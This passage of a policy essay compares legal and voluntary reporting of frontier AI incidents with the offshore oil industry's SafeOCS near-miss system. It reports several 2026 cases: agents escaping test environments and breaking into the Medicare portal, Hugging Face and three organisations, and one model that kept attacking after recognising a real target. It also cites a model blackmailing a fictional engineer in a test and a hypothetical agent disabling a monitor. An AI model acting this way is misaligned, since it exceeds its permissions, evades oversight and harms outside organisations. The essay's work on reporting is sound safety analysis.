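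Under these definitions, the first trigger would not apply if hackers stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt. The company might have to tell the AI Office within five days, but it could have nothing to report to California.

The deception trigger is the closest either law comes to requiring near-miss reports, because it can apply even when no harm occurs. But it leaves the company a lot of room for judgement. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) might switch off a monitoring tool because the tool was slowing its work. The company would have to decide whether that was deception and whether it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

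| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The four critical safety incidents | The same four |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
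| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Trade secrets protected | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
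| Near misses | Only alongside a serious incident | Only if the deception trigger applies | Only if the deception trigger applies |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations has a duty to report, but the penalties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with revenues below that threshold could therefore ignore the duty without risking a fine under either law.

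The two states keep the reports secret mainly from the public. According to CalMatters (2025), California can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. California's law also lets officials pass them to the federal government and other state agencies. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue the company for penalties. Neither law forbids officials from using a report against the company that filed it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of California's reports are unclear.

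The public will receive anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. So few companies train models this large that the summaries may have to be very vague to keep the companies anonymous.

California has two other sources of information that offshore regulators would recognise. Large developers must normally send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Employees who work on these risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. New York requires the same summaries.

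### Could federal law replace the state laws?

Congress had not created a general duty to report frontier AI incidents when the two states passed their laws. Both laws allow the state to let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead, if it is at least as strict, though New York would still require copies of the reports.

President Trump signed an executive order to limit state regulation of AI in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override both the RAISE Act and SB 53, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it.

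### What companies share voluntarily

The main private channel between companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. xAI and the Chinese developers were not signatories.

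An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers does not clearly fit any of these categories, although a company could describe it as a dangerous capability. The exchange is private, so outsiders cannot judge how much members send. It also depends on an agreement between companies, which cannot protect a document from a subpoena as a statute can.

Companies publish some test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In May 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described how the model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test. California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and they can do this in a system card. But a system card mostly covers one model at the time of its release and isn't a running record of what goes wrong inside the company.

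Public databases are meant to provide such a record. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports. Both depend heavily on the press. Under the EU's code, companies should check incident databases for problems with their own models. This may help them find harm caused by customers, but it will not uncover an incident that only the developer's staff could have seen.

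### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password.

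In November, the government released to parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show who learned of the breach and when. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
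| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials find out | 92 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. The company wrote that the agent had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

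By 24 September the government had announced that the agent had obtained public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

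OpenAI probably had no duty under any AI law to tell Australia sooner. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, though the government plans to introduce one in 2027. On the published facts, the breach met none of California's four triggers. It injured nobody, did not involve OpenAI's model weights and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. New York's law, which has the same triggers, was not yet in force.

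The EU's code is the most likely to have applied, because it covers serious cyberattacks. If it did, and if OpenAI understood by 12 August what had happened, its report was due by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and none of these rules requires a company to notify an organisation attacked by its model.

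A tighter deadline would also not have shortened the longest delay. OpenAI seems to have taken up to 54 days to find the breach, which it discovered in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Reporting deadlines start only when a company knows, or at least suspects, that something has happened. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore report an incident long after it happened without breaking the rules.

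### Nineteen cases

The Medicare breach was one of several incidents that became public in the second half of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic later said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

OpenAI did not disclose everything at first. In early September, Reuters revealed that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and said it was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These six reports were the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of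 agents going rogue*).

OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI published 19 cases, which is more than the law clearly required, and other developers can learn from them. The cases also identify the company, unlike the near misses in SafeOCS. But OpenAI decides which incidents to publish and when, so outsiders can't tell whether the 19 cases are nearly all of the serious ones or a small selection. As with equipment failures offshore, a high count doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are more dangerous than those of a company that has published nothing.

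OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the European Commission's AI Office documents about the Hugging Face breach and the Claude attacks. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

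It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of this limit. The argument for coverage is that a company that lets an agent escape may have failed to assess its risks properly, even during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still studying the companies' replies and could open formal proceedings that month or in January.

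If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the EU's reporting duty has a large gap because it doesn't cover incidents during internal testing. Developers test their newest models internally before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did with the Medicare agent.

### Near misses that nobody has to report

Suppose an agent at one company tries to escape from its test environment and a firewall stops it. The company might fix the weakness the agent found and tell nobody. Another company using the same software could have the same weakness and learn of it only when one of its own agents escapes.

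The laws described here don't require the first company to report that attempt unless the agent's behaviour meets the deception trigger in California's law or, from January, New York's. The company could warn other members of the Frontier Model Forum or publish an account, but neither would give it legal protection. No public channel yet collects near misses from several AI developers, bars regulators and litigants from using the reports against the developers, and publishes the combined lessons.

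The Medicare agent's failed attempt to break into the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was a near miss of this kind. It came before the successful break-in, so an alert then might have given OpenAI a chance to stop the agent.

New York could require companies to report some near misses without passing another law, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Companies would still have reason to be cautious about what they wrote, because the office could pass their reports to the attorney general.

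## Which parts of SafeOCS would work for frontier AI, and which would not?

SafeOCS gives offshore companies somewhere to report near misses without risking a fine. AI developers have no equivalent. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out. Several published proposals would change this, most of them modeled mainly on aviation.

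### The aviation model

Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots and other aviation workers report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. Pilots who report promptly also get limited immunity. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes reporting that he had strayed into controlled airspace because another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. He reported it because ASRS was "a credible place to tell the truth".

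In January 2025, ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposed a voluntary, confidential federal hub for AI incidents, modelled partly on ASRS. In August 2026, a group that included Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) also cites ASRS as a precedent. Other proposals add precedents from nuclear power and the life sciences (*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025)) or banking (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026)).

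None of them appears to draw on offshore oil and gas, which is also not among the nine American industries that Wei and Heim (2025) compare in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The judgements below about which parts of SafeOCS would transfer are therefore original analysis. The facts about AI incidents and proposals come from the sources named.

The offshore comparison is useful because SafeOCS relies on companies and their databases, which are more like AI developers' records than the reports from individual pilots that ASRS relies on. ASRS has also proved hard to copy. It has received more than two million reports since 1975, but when the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system, which NASA also runs, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join, because the developers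 compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

### Who would run it?

BSEE got CIPSEA's protection for SafeOCS by signing an agreement with BTS, a statistical agency. A federal AI office could do the same, so a voluntary American scheme would not necessarily need a new law. But the clearest protection from subpoenas comes from BTS's own statute, and a statistical agency without a similar statute could not promise as much protection.

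BTS could run the scheme itself. AI has little to do with transport, but the same is true of oil wells, and Collia and Moreau note that BTS has also run near-miss systems for railways and metros. BTS has some experience with AI as a tool, and its *SafeMTS Report* (2025) describes how it used language models to analyse near misses at sea. Working out why an agent escaped takes different skills, so BTS would have to hire outside experts, as it did for offshore equipment.

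The Commerce Department has an AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which should know the subject better. However, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer might reasonably wonder where its confidential reports would end up. It would be safer for CAISSI to help design the form and for a statistical agency to hold the answers.

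In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to alert the government, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. This may be a good way to get urgent warnings to people who can act on them, but it is not a confidential statistical programme like SafeOCS, and companies would be unwise to treat it as one.

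A new law would be needed to make near-miss reports compulsory or to let the statistical agency pass on an urgent warning. One bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a confidential channel for reports from developers and the public. Accepting reports from individuals would avoid a weakness of SafeOCS, which now invites reports only from companies. The bill would also override the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

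### Five companies are hard to hide

About five developers make the leading models. Suppose they report 40, 12, 2, 1 and 0 attempted escapes in one quarter. The company that reported 12 could subtract its own figure from the total of 55 and get 43, which is within 7.5 percent of the highest figure, 40. An agency that used the p-percent rule with a threshold of 10 percent would have to withhold the total.

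Breaking the figures down makes this worse. If the five companies reported 60 incidents a year, and the agency sorted them into ten categories and published every quarter, the average category would contain 1.5 incidents:

60 ÷ (10 × 4) = 1.5

SafeOCS's dashboard hides any count below five, so most of this table would be asterisks.

AI companies also publish some incidents under their own names. OpenAI had published 19 by mid-October 2026. If the published total from confidential reports for the same period and type of incident was 25, anyone could subtract those 19 and conclude that the other developers had at most six between them.

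Incident descriptions would be even harder to anonymize. During a test, one of Anthropic's Claude models published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Removing Anthropic's name from a description of the incident would not have hidden the company's identity from the registry, the security company whose scanner ran the code, or anyone they told.

More members would help. More than 120 organisations back SAFE, and the proposal covers cloud providers, toolmakers and companies that use AI as well as developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) gives a separate reason to look beyond the largest developers. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. But more members would not hide the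 source of an incident that only a frontier developer could have had.

An AI scheme should probably focus on restricting how anyone can use the reports and give up on hiding companies' identities completely. CIPSEA does both, but a law could do only the first, barring regulators and litigants from using a report even if every reader had guessed which company wrote it. This protection would be limited, because a litigant who guessed correctly could still demand the company's original logs.

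### What counts as the same failure?

BTS can combine reports about blowout preventers because different rigs use similar parts that fail in similar ways, such as seals that leak. AI researchers have no agreed way to classify failures, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that laws and databases differ even on whether a near miss counts as an incident.

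The break-ins that came to light in July 2026 show the difficulty. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment, then broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases that look similar to an outsider. Claude models were told to find hidden information by hacking into fictional computers, and that they had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

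It is unclear whether a database should file these cases together as "escapes". Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. That classification is convenient for Anthropic, although the open connection supports it. But one of its models kept attacking after recognising that it had reached a real company. If the form allowed only one cause, as in many SafeOCS pilot records, the record would omit either the open connection or the model's behaviour.

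Even counting cases is difficult. Anthropic's could be counted as three incidents, six test runs, or more than 15 affected systems if each machine that ran the malicious package counts separately.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Anthropic first found three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth after scanning about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

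3 ÷ 141,006 × 100,000 ≈ 2.1 per 100,000 runs

4 ÷ 481,000,000 × 100,000 ≈ 0.0008 per 100,000 transcripts

The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, although both describe largely the same incidents. The first is closer to the "BOP days" measure that BTS uses for drilling rigs, because it includes only the occasions when this kind of failure was possible. An AI scheme would need every company to count those occasions the same way.

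SafeOCS's equipment reports would work much better for the ordinary software around a model than for the model itself. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments built by the same outside partner. Different developers may also use the same programs to isolate agents, record their actions or control their internet access. Like a faulty valve, a flawed program can be identified by its version number and fixed by its supplier.

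### Months or days

SafeOCS updates its equipment dashboards monthly, but under the plan for its near-miss pilot, turning companies' records into a public report would take about six months. AI developers reacted to the Hugging Face breach within days.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent has broken in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
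| 23 July | Anthropic starts to search its own test records |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents, the earliest from April |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

Anthropic says the review was a response to OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

AI developers could use shared reports to find incidents they had missed, because they can keep complete transcripts and search them again once they know what to look for. Offshore companies have no good equivalent, since they cannot check past drilling for a missed kick unless someone recorded the right measurements. The most valuable thing for AI developers to share quickly may therefore be a description of the warning signs, such as a test agent contacting a public software registry, rather than a count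 of incidents.

Speed also has limits. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught the intruder before OpenAI came forward. A near miss that stays inside one company has no outside victim who could force it to disclose what happened. A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several signs weeks earlier that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. Like Transocean after the North Sea near miss, OpenAI needed to act on information it already had, and no industry database could have made it do so.

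### When the lesson is also the method

A description of a failed valve doesn't help anyone cause a blowout, but an account of how an AI agent escaped may let someone else break into the same software, at least until the supplier repairs it. Wei and Heim therefore distinguish security flaws, which are risky to publish, from safety hazards, which other companies need to understand. The Hugging Face breach involved both, because a model behaved badly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

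In the software industry, people who find such a flaw routinely tell the supplier privately, wait for a repair and then publish the details. An AI scheme could do the same, with a deadline so that a slow supplier could not keep the flaw secret indefinitely. SafeOCS's equipment rules already include the first step by requiring operators to notify the manufacturer.

Secrecy about capabilities is a harder problem. Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased research model had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into a company's application. Rivals and foreign governments could learn something about Anthropic's progress from that, but other developers need such details. After the Hugging Face breach, AI executives wanted to know how the model had justified its actions to itself, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Published totals would not include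 that information.

CircleID proposes a default of "reports confidential, lessons public", with narrow, temporary exceptions. Accascina would let the company involved correct errors and point out dangers, but not decide alone whether publication was safe. This seems right, though somebody would still have to judge each exception, and few people outside the developers know enough about frontier models to do it.

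### One escape from a test environment

Suppose an agent at Developer A is doing a programming exercise in a closed test environment. A logging program sends records of the agent's activity to another computer, and the agent finds it can send web requests by the same route. It reads a public page that contains the answer. A monitor detects the traffic and stops the agent after 20 minutes. The agent has not broken into anything or hurt anyone. Developer B uses the same logging program.

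Developer A blocks the route that afternoon. If the developer belongs to a scheme like the voluntary part of SafeOCS, it includes the event in its next quarterly upload, up to three months later. Analysts record an escape without consequences. An expert spots the weakness in the logging program, but no other developer has reported it, and naming the program might identify Developer A, so the disclosure board removes the program's name. Some months later the public learns how many escapes developers reported, or learns nothing because the number was too small to publish.

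The outcome would be better if the scheme treated the logging program like a failed production valve.

| | Handled as a voluntary near miss | Handled as an equipment failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | A private comparison with the combined figures | The same, and perhaps the supplier's help in finding the cause |
| The program's supplier | Nothing, unless A chooses to tell it | Written notice within 30 days |
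| Developer B | Perhaps a total, months later | Perhaps a repair from the supplier |
| The regulator | Published totals only | A's name and the date, but not what failed |
| The public | Perhaps a total | Perhaps a total, updated monthly |

Even 30 days is too long if Developer B runs thousands of agents in the meantime. SAFE's draft would get a first report sooner. Members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would also keep the agent's instructions, actions and permissions as evidence. An Nvidia executive compared the software that records these to an aircraft's flight recorder.

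Suppose the agent had used the open route to break into a hospital's server. Under SafeOCS's rules, the statisticians could not warn the hospital without Developer A's consent. SAFE's draft would have members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Any AI scheme needs a similar duty outside the confidential channel.

### For and against a copy

Supporters of an AI version of SafeOCS could point out that near misses at AI companies are currently reported to almost no one. The Hugging Face break-in was far more serious than a near miss, yet Californian officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A company that expects a lawsuit may also write less down. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents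 if courts could not obtain the reports. Survey answers are weaker evidence than behavior, but the fear of lawsuits is real. SafeOCS showed that nine companies with incompatible databases could overcome their legal worries and pool their records, and an AI version could begin under existing law.

The main danger is that a confidential scheme would replace detailed public disclosure, which is better. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts under their own names, and at least one of those accounts led a rival to find its own break-ins within days. If both companies could have filed confidential reports instead and said they had met their obligations, Anthropic might have waited months for a vague total, and the affected organisations might not have heard at all. This danger was smaller offshore, because few companies there were already publishing their near misses.

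Confidential reporting also can't reveal incidents that a company hasn't noticed. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. Nobody reads most of an agent's transcripts, whereas someone on a rig usually sees a dropped pipe.

On balance, the legal protection and the duty to tell suppliers about failed equipment are worth copying. Anonymous totals would not be very useful with so few companies. Any scheme should also make explicit that a confidential report doesn't excuse a company from warning victims or publicly reporting a serious incident.

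### Three alternatives

| | Who learns the details | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reports to a regulator | The regulator | Days | Companies may report only what they must |
| A trusted exchange among developers | Members | Hours or days | Outsiders can't check it, and it has no special legal protection |
| Two tracks, with compulsory reports of serious incidents and protected reports of near misses | The regulator for serious incidents, a separate body for near misses | Days, if the rules set short deadlines | Companies may dispute which track applies |

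Named reporting can change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research that found consumer complaints of identity theft were 10.1 percent lower, on average, where American states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. The same research shows how much the wording of the rules matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Where states closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. An AI developer could similarly use a vague term such as "loss of control" to avoid reporting.

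A trusted exchange could pass on an attack method without publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum's members have already agreed to share such information, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they had put the agreement into practice. SAFE would be a larger exchange with more public results. Its draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers" and gives companies that report no formal legal protection. CircleID objects to the limited role for governments, since ASRS works partly because a public body runs it.

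The two-track system seems the best of the three, and it has a precedent in European cybersecurity law. EU rules define a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but that someone prevented, and they make reporting near misses voluntary, as *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025) explains. Requiring reports of every near miss would have cost a great deal and produced many false alarms.

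GovAI would go further and require developers to report near misses too, including those during training, testing and internal use, and would have independent investigators examine the serious ones. The unreported valve failures offshore suggest that a legal requirement alone would leave some near misses unreported. BTS could find those failures only because they also appeared in the regulator's files. GovAI also recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. This could provide the same kind of check, because an inspector could search a sample of the logs for escapes that the company had not reported.

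The boundary between the tracks should depend on something a company can't easily dispute. One candidate is whether an agent used somebody else's system without permission. By that test, reports of the break-ins at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations would be compulsory even if nobody lost anything. So would a report of an episode Hoefer describes, in which an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. Developer A's escape in the example would go to the protected track. SAFE's draft is similarly strict: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

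### Would companies join before a disaster?

The offshore system took a long time to build, even after a disaster. The last column applies the same intervals to AI, starting from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026.

| Step | Offshore date | Time after Macondo | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSEE and BTS sign their agreement | August 2013 | 3 years 4 months | November 2029 |
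| SafeOCS opens | May 2015 | 5 years | July 2031 |
| Equipment reports become compulsory | July 2016 | 6 years 3 months | October 2032 |
| Nine-company pilot ends | June 2019 | 9 years 2 months | September 2035 |

These dates would be far too late for frontier AI. Anthropic ran its first cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, with a set of 40 challenges. Seventeen months later, it was contacting and apologizing to real companies that its models had broken into during such tests.

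Part of the offshore delay was procedural. In February 2015 the Bureau of Transportation Statistics was still answering public comments on its request for permission to collect near-miss reports (*Agency Information Collection Activity; Response to Comments*, 2015). Much of the rest came from finding a design that companies would accept. Collia and Moreau describe two years of work with the Society of Petroleum Engineers, ending in an April 2016 summit of 62 people from 47 companies. AI companies could skip some of this work by starting from an existing agreement and changing the parts that don't fit.

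The AI efforts have begun faster than SafeOCS did. The SAFE draft appeared two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the White House task force started work in October with a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But SAFE is still a draft, not a working system, and the contributors that the Linux Foundation names are Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

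An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 partly supports this, since it searched its records and published the results although no victim had complained. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI went first. OpenAI made its disclosure after Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, and Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure.

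Legal protection might persuade companies to report earlier. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would reduce penalties for companies that report early and candidly. The Super Intelligence Force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Politicians may find this hard to defend. Justin Flores, a reader commenting on the CircleID article, thought that after so many escapes, lawmakers would struggle to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. A narrower protection that kept the report itself from being used as evidence, but left the company liable for any harm, would be easier to justify.

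AI companies would probably sign a data-sharing agreement before a disaster, especially under White House scrutiny. They would be much less certain to keep sending useful records, and in the offshore industry the number of signatories was a poor guide to whether companies did so. Having only five frontier developers makes their reports hard to anonymise, but it would help keep the data coming, because a government could publish every quarter which of them had sent any.
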